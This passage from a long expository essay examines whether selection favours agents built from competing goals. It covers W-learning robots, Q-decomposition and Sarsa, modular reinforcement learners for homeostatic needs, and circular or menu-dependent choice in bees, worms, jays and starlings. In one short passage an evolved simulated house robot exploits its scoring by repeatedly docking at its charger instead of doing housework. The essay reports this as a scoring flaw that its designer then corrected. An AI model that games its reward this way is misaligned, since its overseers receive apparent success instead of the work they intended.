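The adding circuit therefore increases the gain by 1/24 − 1/27 = 1/216, or about 0.005 per decision. If the energy it uses outweighs that increase, the best available animal is the one whose three modules permanently disagree. Selection strongly favours bids of the right size, which raise the gain from 0 to 0.037, but only weakly favours replacing the rule that the highest bid wins.

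This animal makes the same mistakes every time. With food at 0.9 and both costs at 0.5, it goes out and loses 0.1. With food at 0.9, danger at 0.7 and no cold, it stays in and misses a gain of 0.2. Livnat and Pippenger (2008), in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*, modelled networks of many simple components and proved a more general result. For almost all behavioural tasks and a wide range of limits on complexity, the best possible decision makers err in repeatable ways. They concluded that violations of rationality in humans and animals are compatible with natural selection, since selection operates under constraints.

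The two results on winner-take-all agents have different limits. The 2006 theorem establishes that an optimal system can contain conflicting agents, but not how often it does. The 2008 theorem covers almost all tasks, but a systematic mistake need not be a circular choice. An animal that always overestimated danger by the same amount would make systematic mistakes, yet its preferences could be transitive. The animal in the burrow can't choose in a circle either, because it has only two options. Both theorems also depend on how tight the limits on computation are, and there is less reason for such faults in a system with far more computing power than it needs.

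Speed is another such constraint. *selection processes for subagents*, a post on LessWrong, describes an animal that suddenly faces a predator and must fight or flee, depending on how strong and fast the predator is. Planning only after learning this could take too long, so it may be safer to have two systems prepare both plans at once and then pick one. The post suggests that similar selection could operate when neural networks train. Experiments that train agents with separate goals can test whether competing modules have an advantage over a single learner.

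### Economists' models of multiple selves

Economists have used agents with several "selves" to explain why people make plans and then fail to keep them. In the best-known version, by Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin, a far-sighted planner tries to control a short-sighted doer. If evolution favours unified agents, economists who use such models need to explain why divided agents would evolve. Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, offer an explanation based on damage from mutations.

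One model compares two designs with three modules each. In the modular design, two advisory modules each recommend an action, and the third carries out whichever recommendation is closer to what it would have chosen itself. As in a winner-take-all agent, one recommendation is carried out unchanged, but here the size of the stakes doesn't affect which one. In the unitary design, all three modules are connected and jointly determine the action. Both designs start with the best action for their environment, and harmful mutations then build up in individual modules.

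Every mutation affects behaviour in the unitary design, whereas the modular design behaves the same way when a single module is damaged. If one adviser is damaged, the third module picks the other adviser's recommendation, and if the third module is damaged, the two advisers still recommend the same action. Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment a modular population therefore grows faster in the long run than a unitary one, even if modular brains use no less energy. Much of this advantage comes from having a spare adviser, so a unitary design with its own backup might do equally well.

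The result is less clear-cut when the environment fluctuates between two states that only the unitary design can tell apart. Bisin and Iantchev assume that the unitary design uses extra energy to achieve this precision. The modular design still wins if it is precise enough, and loses if it is so imprecise that it ignores large changes. The comparison has the same form as *pL* − *c*, with a benefit that depends on how often the environment changes and extra energy that the unitary design uses all the time.

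Their numerical example shows how internal conflict can persist with and without affecting behaviour. In an environment that never changes, about 63% of the modular population ends up with conflicting modules, yet almost everyone takes the best action, because only disagreements that make no difference survive selection. When the environment switches every generation, 78% have conflicting modules, and between 45% and 90% of the population takes an inferior action in any given generation. This variety helps the population, since some members are already suited to the next change, but it doesn't benefit the individuals that choose badly now.

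Bisin and Iantchev contrast their account with three earlier ones. In the models of Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin (2005) and of Nick Netzer (2009), multiple selves arose in response to particular choices that people faced in the evolutionary past. Neither model has any conflict while those past conditions last, so both treat today's conflicts as a remnant of them. In the model of Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels (2006), internal conflict is useful in itself, because people can't fully observe the state of their environment. If conflict is a remnant, continued selection should slowly remove it once the environment stabilises, but if it protects against damage or limited information, it should last as long as those problems do.

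The modules in Bisin and Iantchev's model all started with the same purpose and disagree only because mutations have damaged some of them. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) instead models brain systems that have different tasks and compete for limited energy. Each system has information about its own needs that the coordinator dividing the energy lacks. A winner-take-all agent has a similar problem if a goal can gain control through a bid that overstates what is at stake. Selection on the whole agent can counteract this by favouring agents whose bids match the stakes, which improves their choices without merging their goals.

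## Experiments with artificial agents built from competing goals

In the 1990s Humphrys simulated robots whose goals bid for control, with the highest bidder choosing the action, and used artificial evolution to improve them. The evolved robots did their tasks well, and their goals still competed for control. But evolution could change only how much reward each goal received, so it could not have replaced the competition with a single utility function. Later experiments compared separate goals with a single learner, but the best-documented of them added up the goals' values instead of letting the highest bidder choose.

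### How W-learning sets the bids

Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, introduced the method by which goals learn their bids from experience. In a state *x*, each goal *i* proposes an action aᵢ with a bid Wᵢ(x), and the robot carries out the action aₖ of the leader *k*, the highest bidder. The world then moves to a new state *y*, and each goal receives its own reward rᵢ. For goal *i* the step was worth

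Rᵢ = rᵢ + γ · max Qᵢ(y, b),

where γ is the discount factor and the last term is the goal's value for its best action *b* in the new state. Each goal uses this number to correct its value for the action that the robot took:

Qᵢ(x, aₖ) ← (1 − α) · Qᵢ(x, aₖ) + α · Rᵢ.

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. Every goal except the leader also corrects its bid:

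Wᵢ(x) ← (1 − α) · Wᵢ(x) + α · (Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − Rᵢ).

If a goal's own action has an expected value of 8 and the goal usually gets 5 when another goal wins, its bid drifts towards 3. If it usually gets 9 instead, its bid drifts towards −1, because the goal does better when it loses.

The competition for a state settles because the lead changes only when another bid rises above the leader's, and bids can't keep rising for ever, since no goal can lose more than its rewards allow. Humphrys points out that the final winner holds its position because of losses it suffered under earlier leaders. Its bid stays fixed while it leads, so the bid may reflect losses caused by a goal that dropped out long ago. Two robots with identical goals could therefore end up with different winners in the same state.

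Each goal learns as if it will choose every later action, so its bid measures only the loss from one interruption, even if the goal is about to lose control for a hundred steps.

### Evolved goals in a grid world

The first test used a grid whose edges wrap round, with a nest, scattered food and predators that move at random. The robot can move one square in any of eight directions or stay still. It can carry one piece of food at a time and can drop it only at the nest. It senses whether it is carrying food. It also senses the direction, but not the distance, of the nest, the nearest visible food and the nearest visible predator.

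Humphrys gave the robot three goals. The food goal gets a reward when the robot picks up food, the nest goal when it arrives at the nest, and the predator goal when a predator disappears from view. Each goal receives only part of the information about the situation. The nest goal, for instance, receives only the direction of the nest.

He tried five reward sizes for each goal, from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes 125 combinations. The best forager had rewards of 0.7 for food, 0.1 for the nest and 0.5 for predators. It collected 7.22 pieces of food per 100 steps and met predators 0.05 times. The seven best foragers all had the smallest nest reward.

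Small changes to the rewards could sharply reduce how much food a robot collected. When the predator reward rose from 0.5 to 0.7 and the other two rewards stayed the same, the best forager's food score fell from 7.22 to 0.37. With the predator reward at 0.7 and the food reward at 0.5, the score was 6.67. Robots with ten of the reward combinations avoided predators completely, but the most successful of these collected only 1.09 pieces of food. Because neighbouring settings can produce such different scores, a search that takes small steps could easily get stuck at a mediocre combination.

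Humphrys then used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the better candidates in a population, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. Each goal now had two rewards, one for success and one for every other step, so the algorithm had six numbers to adjust. It scored a robot by the food it collected per run minus its encounters with predators, with a chosen weight on each. For five pairs of weights it found three different robots:

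| Weight on an encounter, relative to food | States won by food, nest and predator goals | Food per run | Encounters per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 49%, 35%, 16% | 3.650 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 35%, 16%, 49% | 2.990 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 20%, 16%, 63% | 2.605 | 0.000 |

Among these three, the first robot scores highest as long as one encounter counts for less than about 1.7 pieces of food, and the last scores highest above about 26 pieces. Selection was therefore applying a weighted sum, though no robot calculated that sum when it acted. As the weight on encounters rose, selection favoured robots in which the predator goal controlled more states.

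In the first robot, the food goal controls almost every state in which the robot carries nothing. Once the robot picks up food, the nest goal takes over if no predator is in sight, and otherwise the nest and predator goals share control. The food goal loses control because its bids drop below zero. It can get another reward only after the robot has dropped its load at the nest, and it can't learn how to get there because it doesn't sense the nest, so it does better when the nest goal chooses the actions. Together the two goals produce a complete foraging trip, although they make no agreement and neither represents the whole trip.

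This is good evidence that selection can tune the goals inside a winner-take-all agent, but it is no evidence that the design would survive competition from a single-utility agent, because the highest bid determined the action in every candidate the search considered. The search therefore could not have found a better rule for combining the goals, even if one existed. The scores recorded only food and encounters, so a robot whose choices formed a cycle would have lost points only where the cycle reduced its food or led it to a predator.

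### A single learner in the house robot's world

Humphrys did test a single learner in his second world, though separately from the genetic search. In that world, a house robot has to pick up dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to a plug to recharge. It earns or loses points for each task.

The first scoring system gave a full point for each arrival at the plug. The genetic search soon found a robot that Humphrys describes as jumping in and out of the plug non-stop. It earned 29.590 points per 100 steps, more than any later robot that did the housework. Selection had worked on the score as written, so Humphrys cut the reward for the plug to 0.1 points and started again.

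Under the revised scoring, Humphrys compared six learning methods with a hand-written program:

| Method | How it chooses | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single learner | One set of action values, learnt from the overall score | 6.285 |
| Hand-written program | Fixed order of priority | 8.612 |
| W-learning, partial view | Highest learnt bid | 13.446 |
| Learnt switch | A controller learns from the overall score which goal to obey | 13.641 |
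| W-learning, full view | Highest learnt bid, with a separate bid for each full state | 14.871 |
| Highest value | The goal with the highest value for its own action | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | Highest bid, computed afresh at each step | 18.212 |

The single learner did worst, but it also had to distinguish 1.2 million states, while none of the separate goals involved more than 30. With nine actions per state, it had 10.8 million values to learn. A table of them would have taken about 40 megabytes, too much for Humphrys's computer, so he used nine small neural networks with ten hidden units each. Training lasted 140,000 steps, so the learner could have visited at most 12% of the states. With a complete table and unlimited experience, it would have converged on the best possible policy for its discounted reward, which no collection of goals could have beaten.

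The comparison was also uneven in how the methods were tuned. For the methods based on bids or highest values, a genetic search looked for good reward sizes, using populations of roughly 60 over roughly 30 generations. For the single learner, Humphrys adjusted only the networks and the amount of replay, meaning how often the learner went back over its stored experiences. The single learner's low score therefore shows how hard the problem was to learn with the memory and experience available. Limits of this kind also made internal conflict worthwhile in Livnat and Pippenger's models.

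The differences among the winner-take-all methods are easier to interpret. Partial-view W-learning and Negotiated W-learning both let the highest bidder choose the action, but the negotiated version scored 35% more. In the partial-view version, the fire goal can't detect whether its rival would take the robot towards the fire or away from it, so it must submit the same bid in both situations. In the negotiated version, each goal recalculates its bid against the current leader until no other goal can outbid it, which took two or three rounds on 98% of steps.

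In *W=Q (Maximize the Best Happiness)*, Humphrys explains that the "highest value" rule can miss an action that is good for both goals. Suppose the first goal values two actions at 1.1 and 1, and the second values them at 0 and 0.9. Under the highest-value rule, the first goal wins with 1.1 and the second gets nothing. Under the bidding rule, the second goal wins because it would lose 0.9 if the other action were taken, while the first loses only 0.1 by giving way. The goals then get 1 and 0.9.

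The search could repair this by multiplying the second goal's values by a constant. But if the roles are reversed in another state, the constant must exceed 1.22 for the second goal to win in the first state and be below 0.82 for it to lose in the other, so no constant works for both. Humphrys thinks the highest-value rule scored well anyway because such conflicts rarely arose in the house. The goals there mostly involve moving in some direction, and two actions that are about equally good for one goal usually point nearly the same way, so they are also similarly good for the other.

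Adding the two goals' values would select the compromise in both states, with a total of 1.9 against 1.1. Humphrys described two methods based on sums but expected them to do worse, partly because of his worry about majorities and partly because the robot might keep switching tasks without finishing any. He concluded from his results that selfish goals were justified, but he did not test these methods, which were the obvious alternative.

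In an appendix, Humphrys gives a rule, suggested by Tony Prescott, that lies between the two. It chooses the action proposed by the goal whose own gain, minus the losses it causes the others, is greatest. If a goal's gain is its value for its own action, this is equivalent to adding up all the goals' values for each proposed action, counting the proposer's value twice, and choosing the action with the highest total. (The remaining terms are the same for every proposal.) Humphrys says the rule seems to be a desirable middle ground. It can still choose only an action that some goal has proposed.

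### When every goal expects to stay in control

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the alternative that Humphrys left untested. Each subagent has its own reward function and runs its own reinforcement learning. It reports its value for every possible action to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest total. They proved that the agent as a whole achieves the best policy if the subagents learn with a method called Sarsa, but can behave suboptimally if they use ordinary Q-learning.

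A small example shows where Q-learning goes wrong. A robot with a food goal and a water goal can go to a camp, which gives each goal a reward of 6, or to a junction. At the junction it can turn left, which gives food 10 and water 0, or right, which gives food 0 and water 10. The example ignores discounting for simplicity.

Q-learning gives the junction a value of 10 for the food goal and 10 for the water goal, because it calculates each value as if that goal will determine which way the robot turns. The arbitrator adds these values and sends the robot to the junction, because the total of 20 exceeds the camp's 12. But only one goal can determine the turn, so the real total is 10.

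In general, the sum of what each goal could get if it had sole control is at least as large as the most that they can get together:

max Q₁ + max Q₂ ≥ max (Q₁ + Q₂).

The two sides are equal if one action is best for every goal. The overestimate is therefore largest in states where the goals conflict most, and an agent that adds up the values is drawn to those states.

A winner-take-all robot makes the same mistake in this example. For both of its goals, the estimated value is 10 for the junction and 6 for the camp, so both propose the junction and there is no conflict for the bids to settle. If the goals then take turns winning, each averages 5, when going to the camp would have given each 6 every time. W-learning has this fault because its formula for Rᵢ uses the goal's own best next action.

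Sarsa removes the mistaken assumption. A goal updates its values using the action the agent will really take next, whichever goal that action favours:

Rᵢ = rᵢ + γ · Qᵢ(y, a′),

where a′ is the arbitrator's choice. If the robot turns left and right equally often, each goal learns that the junction is worth 5 to it. The totals are then 10 for the junction and 12 for the camp, and the robot goes to the camp.

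With this repair and the arbitrator, the agent does maximise the sum of its goals' expected rewards. The values for all the goals now refer to the same policy, so they can be added, and the total is what a single learner would estimate from the combined reward. The agent still has separate parts with separate rewards, but it behaves as a monolithic agent would.

Humphrys, in *Summary*, treats adding up the goals' values as equivalent to using a single Q-learner if every goal can see the full state. The junction shows that seeing the full state isn't enough. A single Q-learner trained on the summed rewards would value the junction at 10, while two separate Q-learners would each value it at 10, for a total of 20. For the two methods to be equivalent, the goals must also learn about the policy they will jointly follow.

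Sarsa could also help a winner-take-all agent. With the corrected values, the camp is worth 6 to each goal and the junction 5, so the robot goes to the camp under the bidding rule too. But even with better forecasts, the bidding rule doesn't add up the goals' values. One goal with a lot at stake can still outbid a majority that has more at stake in total, even when there are no future rewards to predict.

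### Stuck between three goals

Q-learning can also cause an agent to stand still forever if the agent adds up its goals' values. In multi-advisor learning, where separate learners advise one decision-maker, researchers call a position where this happens an attractor.

Suppose a robot is at the centre of three paths, one leading to food, one to water and one to a warm place. Each site is one step away and gives the matching goal a single reward of 10 when the robot first arrives. The robot has to return through the centre to get from one site to another, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9.

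If the robot goes to the food, the food goal gets 10 at once. The water goal expects to take over on the next step, return to the centre and reach the water on the third step, so it values the move at 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The warmth goal does the same. If the robot stays where it is, each of the three goals expects to take over on the next step and reach its site then, so each values staying at 9. The totals are:

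| Action | Food | Water | Warmth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the food | 10 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 26.2 |
| Go to the water | 8.1 | 10 | 8.1 | 26.2 |
| Go to the warm place | 8.1 | 8.1 | 10 | 26.2 |
| Stay | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

The robot stays. Nothing has changed on the next step, so it stays again, and it never collects anything. If it had visited the three sites in turn, it would have earned 10 on each of the first, third and fifth steps, for a discounted total of about 24.7.

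For *n* goals arranged like this, staying wins whenever

nγ > 1 + (n − 1)γ²,

which is true for any γ between 1/(n − 1) and 1. With three goals the threshold is 0.5. With two goals it is 1, so an agent with only two goals never stalls this way. With eight goals it is about 0.14. Humphrys's house robot had eight goals and a discount factor of 0.6, so adding up its separately learnt values could have caused trouble of this kind, although its rooms were less symmetrical.

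The winner-take-all robot doesn't get stuck here because no goal proposes staying. Each goal proposes its own site and would lose 10 − 8.1 = 1.9 if the robot went to another one, so the bids tie and any tie-breaking rule sends the robot to one of the sites. The remaining two goals then both propose returning to the centre, and the tie-break decides which site the robot visits next. The robot completes the tour and earns the full 24.7 without ever adding its goals' values together.

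Sarsa also fixes the fault in the agent that adds up values. If the robot always stays, the learned value of staying becomes zero for every goal. Going to a site then looks better as soon as an exploratory step takes the robot to one. Under the policy of visiting all three sites, waiting one step first delays every visit and reduces the total from 24.7 to 22.2. Humphrys feared that agents using sums would dither, and the one in this example does when the values for each goal are learned separately by Q-learning. The dithering comes from mistaken forecasts of the agent's behaviour, and it disappears when the learned values reflect what the agent will actually do.

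### One network or one for each need

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) made a more even comparison between a single learner and separate ones. The agent lives in a grid with four resources and has an internal level for each, much as an animal has levels of water and sugar. Each level starts at 0.5, and the agent has to raise it to 5 and keep it there. At every step, each level falls by 0.004 and rises by the amount of that resource at the agent's new location. Each resource is concentrated in its own corner of the grid, so the agent can't meet all its needs by staying in one place.

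The monolithic agent is one deep Q-network, a neural network that learns action values. Its reward is the reduction in a combined measure of need,

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴),

where each *d* is the distance of one level from its target. The modular agent has four such networks. The reward of each is the reduction in its own d², with no contribution from the other needs. All the networks see the surrounding squares and all four internal levels, and the two agents have the same total number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million. The researchers first tuned the discount factor and other settings for the single network and then gave the modular agent the same ones, which if anything favours the single network.

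The modular agent adds up the four networks' values for each move and takes the move with the highest total. Unlike a winner-take-all agent, it can therefore choose a move that no network ranks first. Any advantage it has over the monolithic agent is evidence for learning about the needs separately, but not for letting one need decide alone.

The modular agent needed less random exploration than the single network. A learner normally has to take random actions at first, because otherwise it may settle on a poor routine before it has seen anything better. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this random phase from 1 step to 10,000. The single network performed better with longer phases, but the modular agent matched or beat the best single networks after only one random step. They propose that when one network determines the action, it takes the agent to places the other networks would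 not have led it to, so acting on one need also provides exploration for the networks that serve the others.

The modular agent also learnt faster, settling at the target levels before the single network, which overshot them. Ignoring irrelevant information partly explained the faster learning in Humphrys's robots, but not here, because every network received the full input.

In the last test, halfway through the 30,000 training steps, the researchers suddenly fixed one internal level at 20, far above any value the networks had been trained on. The modular agent kept the other three levels close to their targets, but the single network's control of them deteriorated and did not clearly recover.

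The reward formula may explain part of this last difference. A level fixed at 20 is 15 away from its target. Suppose one of the other needs improves from a distance of 2 to a distance of 1 while the remaining two are on target. Before the level was fixed, the combined measure D would have fallen from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. Afterwards, if the formula still included the fixed level, D would fall only from about 225.04 to 225.00, for a reward of about 0.03. The single network's reward for the same improvement would be about 90 times smaller, while the corresponding module would still receive 3.

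The two agents had slightly different tasks even before the change. For example, all four levels could be 2 away from their targets, or one could be 4 away and the others on target. The combined measure is 8 in the first state and 16 in the second, so the single network's reward favoured the first. The modules' four measures add up to 16 in both. The researchers judged performance by the plain sum of the distances, which is 8 in the first state and 4 in the second, so the single network was being trained to favour the state that scored worse on the test. Training a single network on the sum of the modules' rewards would show how much of the modular advantage comes from having separate learners.

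The modules were also vulnerable to the faults of separate Q-learning, since each network estimated future reward as if it would choose the next move. The agent still performed well. Its discount factor of 0.5 was above the threshold of one third for a stalemate between four goals in the example of the paths, but a permanent stalemate was less likely here because the agent could not stand still and its needs changed as it satisfied them.

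The journal article *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) reports similar benefits on the same kind of task in a wider range of simulated environments. Modular agents explored without outside prompting, adapted to changing surroundings, and kept their internal levels stable as the number of competing needs grew. The article attributes the adaptability and stability to the built-in exploration and to more efficient internal representations. These are advantages in learning, so they would matter less to an agent that had already mastered its environment.

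Keeping a separate value for each need also helps when needs change quickly. *Reward Bases*, which presents a model of learning with several types of reward, discusses a related model in which the current priority of a need scales its reward before learning, and the agent acts on the sum of the learnt values. A sudden thirst therefore affects the value of water only through new experience. A designer could instead store unscaled values and multiply them by the priorities when the agent chooses. If food is worth 6 and water 4, and thirst suddenly triples the priority of water, the agent compares 6 with 12 and heads for the water at once. The switch is not inconsistent, because the agent's state has changed.

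## Inconsistent choice in animals

Biologists have reported circular or menu-dependent choices in honeybees, jays, hummingbirds, worms and slime moulds. Such choices should be very rare if selection reliably removed inconsistency, because natural selection has shaped animals' choices for hundreds of millions of years, compared with about thirty generations for Humphrys's simulated robots. But biologists have also found orderly choices in fruit flies and ant colonies, and at least one apparent inconsistency disappeared when experimenters controlled how much the animals had eaten.

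### Circles and changing menus

In 1994 the biologist Sharoni Shafir reported that honeybees had intransitive, or circular, preferences among artificial flowers. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes the experiment, in which he offered worker bees four types of flower, from A, which was short and held a weak sugar solution, to D, which was long and held a strong one.

A simple rule could produce such a circle. Suppose each flower type from A to D is one step longer and sweeter than the last, and a bee prefers shorter flowers unless the difference in sweetness is large. It then takes A over B, B over C and C over D, but D over A. Only one feature decides each comparison, as in a winner-take-all agent, though the circle has a different cause. Such an agent can't produce a circle from two goals with fixed scores, whereas this bee does because it ignores small differences in sweetness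 that add up to a large one.

*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a clearer circle in a nematode worm. At one combination of doses, the worms significantly preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Pooled choices can form a circle even if each animal ranks the options consistently, but the researchers ruled out this explanation. They traced the circle to effects within single sensory neurons, so it didn't require competition between goals. They had adjusted the doses to find a full circle, so the result shows that worms can choose this way, but not how often they do.

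Other experiments looked for menu dependence. Bateson et al. (2002) offered rufous hummingbirds one flower type with 15 microlitres of 40% sugar solution and another with 45 microlitres of 30%. They then added a decoy, an option meant to be less attractive than the other two, with 10 microlitres of 35%. With the decoy present, the birds preferred the 45-microlitre flower more strongly.

The biologist Thomas Waite published two studies of gray jays in 2001. One reported intransitive preferences. In the other, he gave two groups of jays 25 choices each between raisins placed half a metre inside tubes, where reaching them presumably felt risky. One group chose between one raisin and three, while the other chose between tubes with one raisin each. Both groups then chose between one raisin 0.3 metres inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 metres inside. The jays that had previously been offered only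 single raisins were more willing to choose the three raisins.

*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* cites Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman's finding that the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell with no brain that spreads towards food, changed its preference between foods when the menu grew. But according to the review *Thoughts from the forest floor*, the slime mould consistently takes the better of two options that differ in only one attribute. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* also lists it among species with transitive choices. An organism can therefore show menu dependence without intransitive choice, the winner-take-all agent's other fault.

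### Orderly choices, and how to recognise them

Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male fruit flies sort ten genetically distinct strains of females into a single ranking without circles. If a coin toss had settled each of the 45 pairs, the chance of such a ranking would have been about one in ten million. The males also produced more offspring with the females they preferred. The ranking largely held when the researchers impaired the flies' sight or their ability to detect chemical cues.

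With only three options, random choices are much more likely to look transitive. An animal that picks at random from each pair will avoid a circle in 75% of tests. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, 36 of 40 female fish (90%) ranked three males without a circle, and four chose in a circle. The 90% is significantly above chance (p = 0.016).

Those four cichlids may have had consistent preferences but made mistakes. Suppose an animal ranks A above B above C, and picks the better option of any pair 90% of the time. The chance that it picks A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1%, and the chance that it picks B over A, C over B and A over C is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%. Its choices will therefore be circular in 9% of tests, close to the 10% in the cichlids. Glimcher (2022) distinguishes this random inconsistency, in which an option's value to the chooser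 varies from moment to moment, from structured inconsistency. Random inconsistency can't explain the worms' choices, because they significantly preferred each odour to the next all the way round the circle.

*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* tested whether the same species of worm behaves as if it maximises utility over both amounts and kinds of food, and found that it does. This is a stricter test than transitivity between pairs, which can't show whether an animal prefers more of a good to less. One nervous system can therefore produce consistent choices among foods and circular choices among odours, so it makes little sense to call a whole species coherent or incoherent.

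Some insects choose more consistently as a group than alone. Stephen Pratt and co-workers found that colonies of house-hunting *Temnothorax* ants did not, in some situations, show the menu effects found in slime moulds. *Decision Rules and Group Rationality* describes research in which animal groups chose rationally even though their members were "irrational" and had not fully explored the alternatives.

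*Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) explains how a colony of very simple members could choose consistently. Each ant only accepts or rejects an option, but ants differ in the quality they require, called their threshold. If the thresholds of 100 ants are spread evenly from 1 to 100, an option of quality 60 gets 60 acceptances and one of quality 70 gets 70, whatever other options are available. A colony that chooses the option with the most acceptances therefore can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though no ant compares options. Colonies of the ant *Myrmica kotokui* preferred the better of two options, and their workers had different thresholds. Such a colony's choice depends on all its members' responses, whereas a winner-take-all agent acts only on its strongest goal.

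### Well-fed starlings

Animals have to learn what their options are by trying them, whereas people can be told. If the options are food, this training changes how hungry the animal is. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, tested whether these changes in hunger could make starlings' choices appear menu-dependent.

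The birds pecked at coloured keys that delivered food after a delay, and then waited 60 seconds before the next trial. They chose mainly between a large, slow reward and a small, fast one. Each decoy gave less food per second of delay than either, but one decoy was much more filling than the other:

| Option | Units of food | Delay in seconds | Food per minute, including the 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
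| Large, slow reward | 5 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Small, fast reward | 2 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Filling decoy | 5 | 20 | 3.8 |
| Meagre decoy | 1 | 4 | 0.9 |

In one experiment, ten birds received free food instead of a decoy, in amounts that mimicked each decoy's effect on how much they ate. They preferred the large reward more strongly when they received less free food (p < 0.008), so hunger alone could shift the preference.

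Twelve other birds had real decoys during training. Six received no correction for the difference in intake, and their preference for the large reward again tended to be stronger with the meagre decoy (p = 0.06). The other six received extra food to equalise their intake, and their preference did not differ detectably between decoys (p = 0.68). In both groups, removing the decoy at the moment of choice, without changing the training, made no detectable difference. Schuck-Paim and colleagues found the apparent violations only when they compared choices that birds had made at different levels of intake.

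This is good evidence that hunger can mimic menu dependence, but groups of six birds are too small to rule out a modest effect of the decoys themselves. Schuck-Paim and colleagues apply the hunger explanation to two of the earlier studies, though they don't claim that it accounts for every reported inconsistency. In Waite's study, the jays that saw three-raisin options had collected about 62 raisins and the other jays about 25, so the other jays had more reason to take a risk for food. In the hummingbird study, the decoy flower yielded 59.5 joules per second, against 81.9 and 92.0 for the other flowers. If a bird visited the decoy a fifth of the time and divided its other visits equally, its intake would fall by about 6%, which could make it favour the richest flower. These reinterpretations don't test the hunger explanation, because nobody had equalised the animals' intake in either experiment.

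Hunger can also make choices more consistent, because mistakes matter more to a hungry animal. Suppose the benefit of food equals the square root of an animal's total reserves. With 4 units in reserve, gaining 5 more instead of 2 adds √9 − √6, or about 0.55, to the benefit. With 20 units in reserve, it adds only √25 − √22, or about 0.31. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* found that monkeys chose more consistently when they were hungry. When one of them, Ada, was full, her choices between foods formed several cycles, as when an animal chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

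### When a circle brings in the most food

A second explanation is that the choices are circular but not mistaken. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston showed that an animal can violate Transitivity while gaining food at the highest possible rate. This can happen because the available foods change over time, and those available now can indicate which will be available later. If the same foods were always available, the animal should take the one with the most energy per unit of handling time, and its choices could not be circular.

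*The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (2017) works through a simplified version with three foods:

| Food | Energy | Handling time | Energy per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| C | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |

A and C disappear after one unit of time, whether or not the animal takes them. B stays throughout if it was there at the start, and a food that was absent at the start never appears. The animal has 20 units of time and can handle one item at a time:

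| On offer at the start | Best plan | Energy | Best plan with a different first choice | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B four times | 32 | A | 20 |
| B and C | C, then B twice | 34 | B four times | 32 |
| A and C | A | 20 | C, then nothing | 18 |
| A, B and C | C, then B twice | 34 | B four times | 32 |

The animal therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. Its choices also depend on the menu, since adding B to a menu of A and C makes it switch from A to C. Yet it always maximises the total energy it collects in 20 units of time. Its utility function assigns values of 34, 32, 20 or 18 to whole feeding sequences, so its preferences among those sequences can't form a cycle. The cycle appears only if an observer treats "C with B to follow" and "C with nothing to follow" as the same outcome.

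People make similar choices. In an example from Amartya Sen, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home when the acquaintance also offers cocaine, because they have learned something about the acquaintance from the extra option.

A trader could not pump this animal as easily as the sheltering robot. Suppose the animal has only A, for a total of 20. Gaining access to B raises the total by 12, and adding C raises it by 2 more. To make the animal want A instead of C, the trader must take B away, which cuts the total from 34 to 18. Going back to A regains 2. The three improvements add up to 16, the same amount the animal lost when the trader took B. The animal might pay for each improvement, but it would be paying to recover what the trader took, and it would never have agreed to that loss.

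An option can also matter as insurance, even when an animal isn't using it. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, explain that a well-fed animal should avoid a dangerous but rich feeding place, but can fall back on it in an emergency. Without that fallback, the animal may have to take more risks elsewhere to keep its energy reserves at a safe level. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, derived circular choice from this effect, and Trimmer (2013), in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*, showed that the best behaviour can depend on which options are available.

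An example, which is not from these papers, illustrates the effect. An animal needs two meals in two days. Under a hedge it is safe, but finds a meal only half the time. In a meadow it always finds one meal, but has a 10% chance of being eaten each day. If these are the only two places, it should go to the meadow on both days, which gives it an 81% chance of survival. Starting under the hedge gives it only a 45% chance, because it cannot catch up if it finds nothing.

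Suppose there is also a beach where the animal always finds two meals but a predator kills it 20% of the time. The best plan is now to start under the hedge, then go to the meadow if it found a meal and to the beach if it didn't. This gives an 85% chance of survival (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8). Starting in the meadow still gives 81%, and starting on the beach gives 80%. The beach is the worst place to start, but adding it changes the best start from the meadow to the hedge. The animal maximises its chance of being alive after two days.

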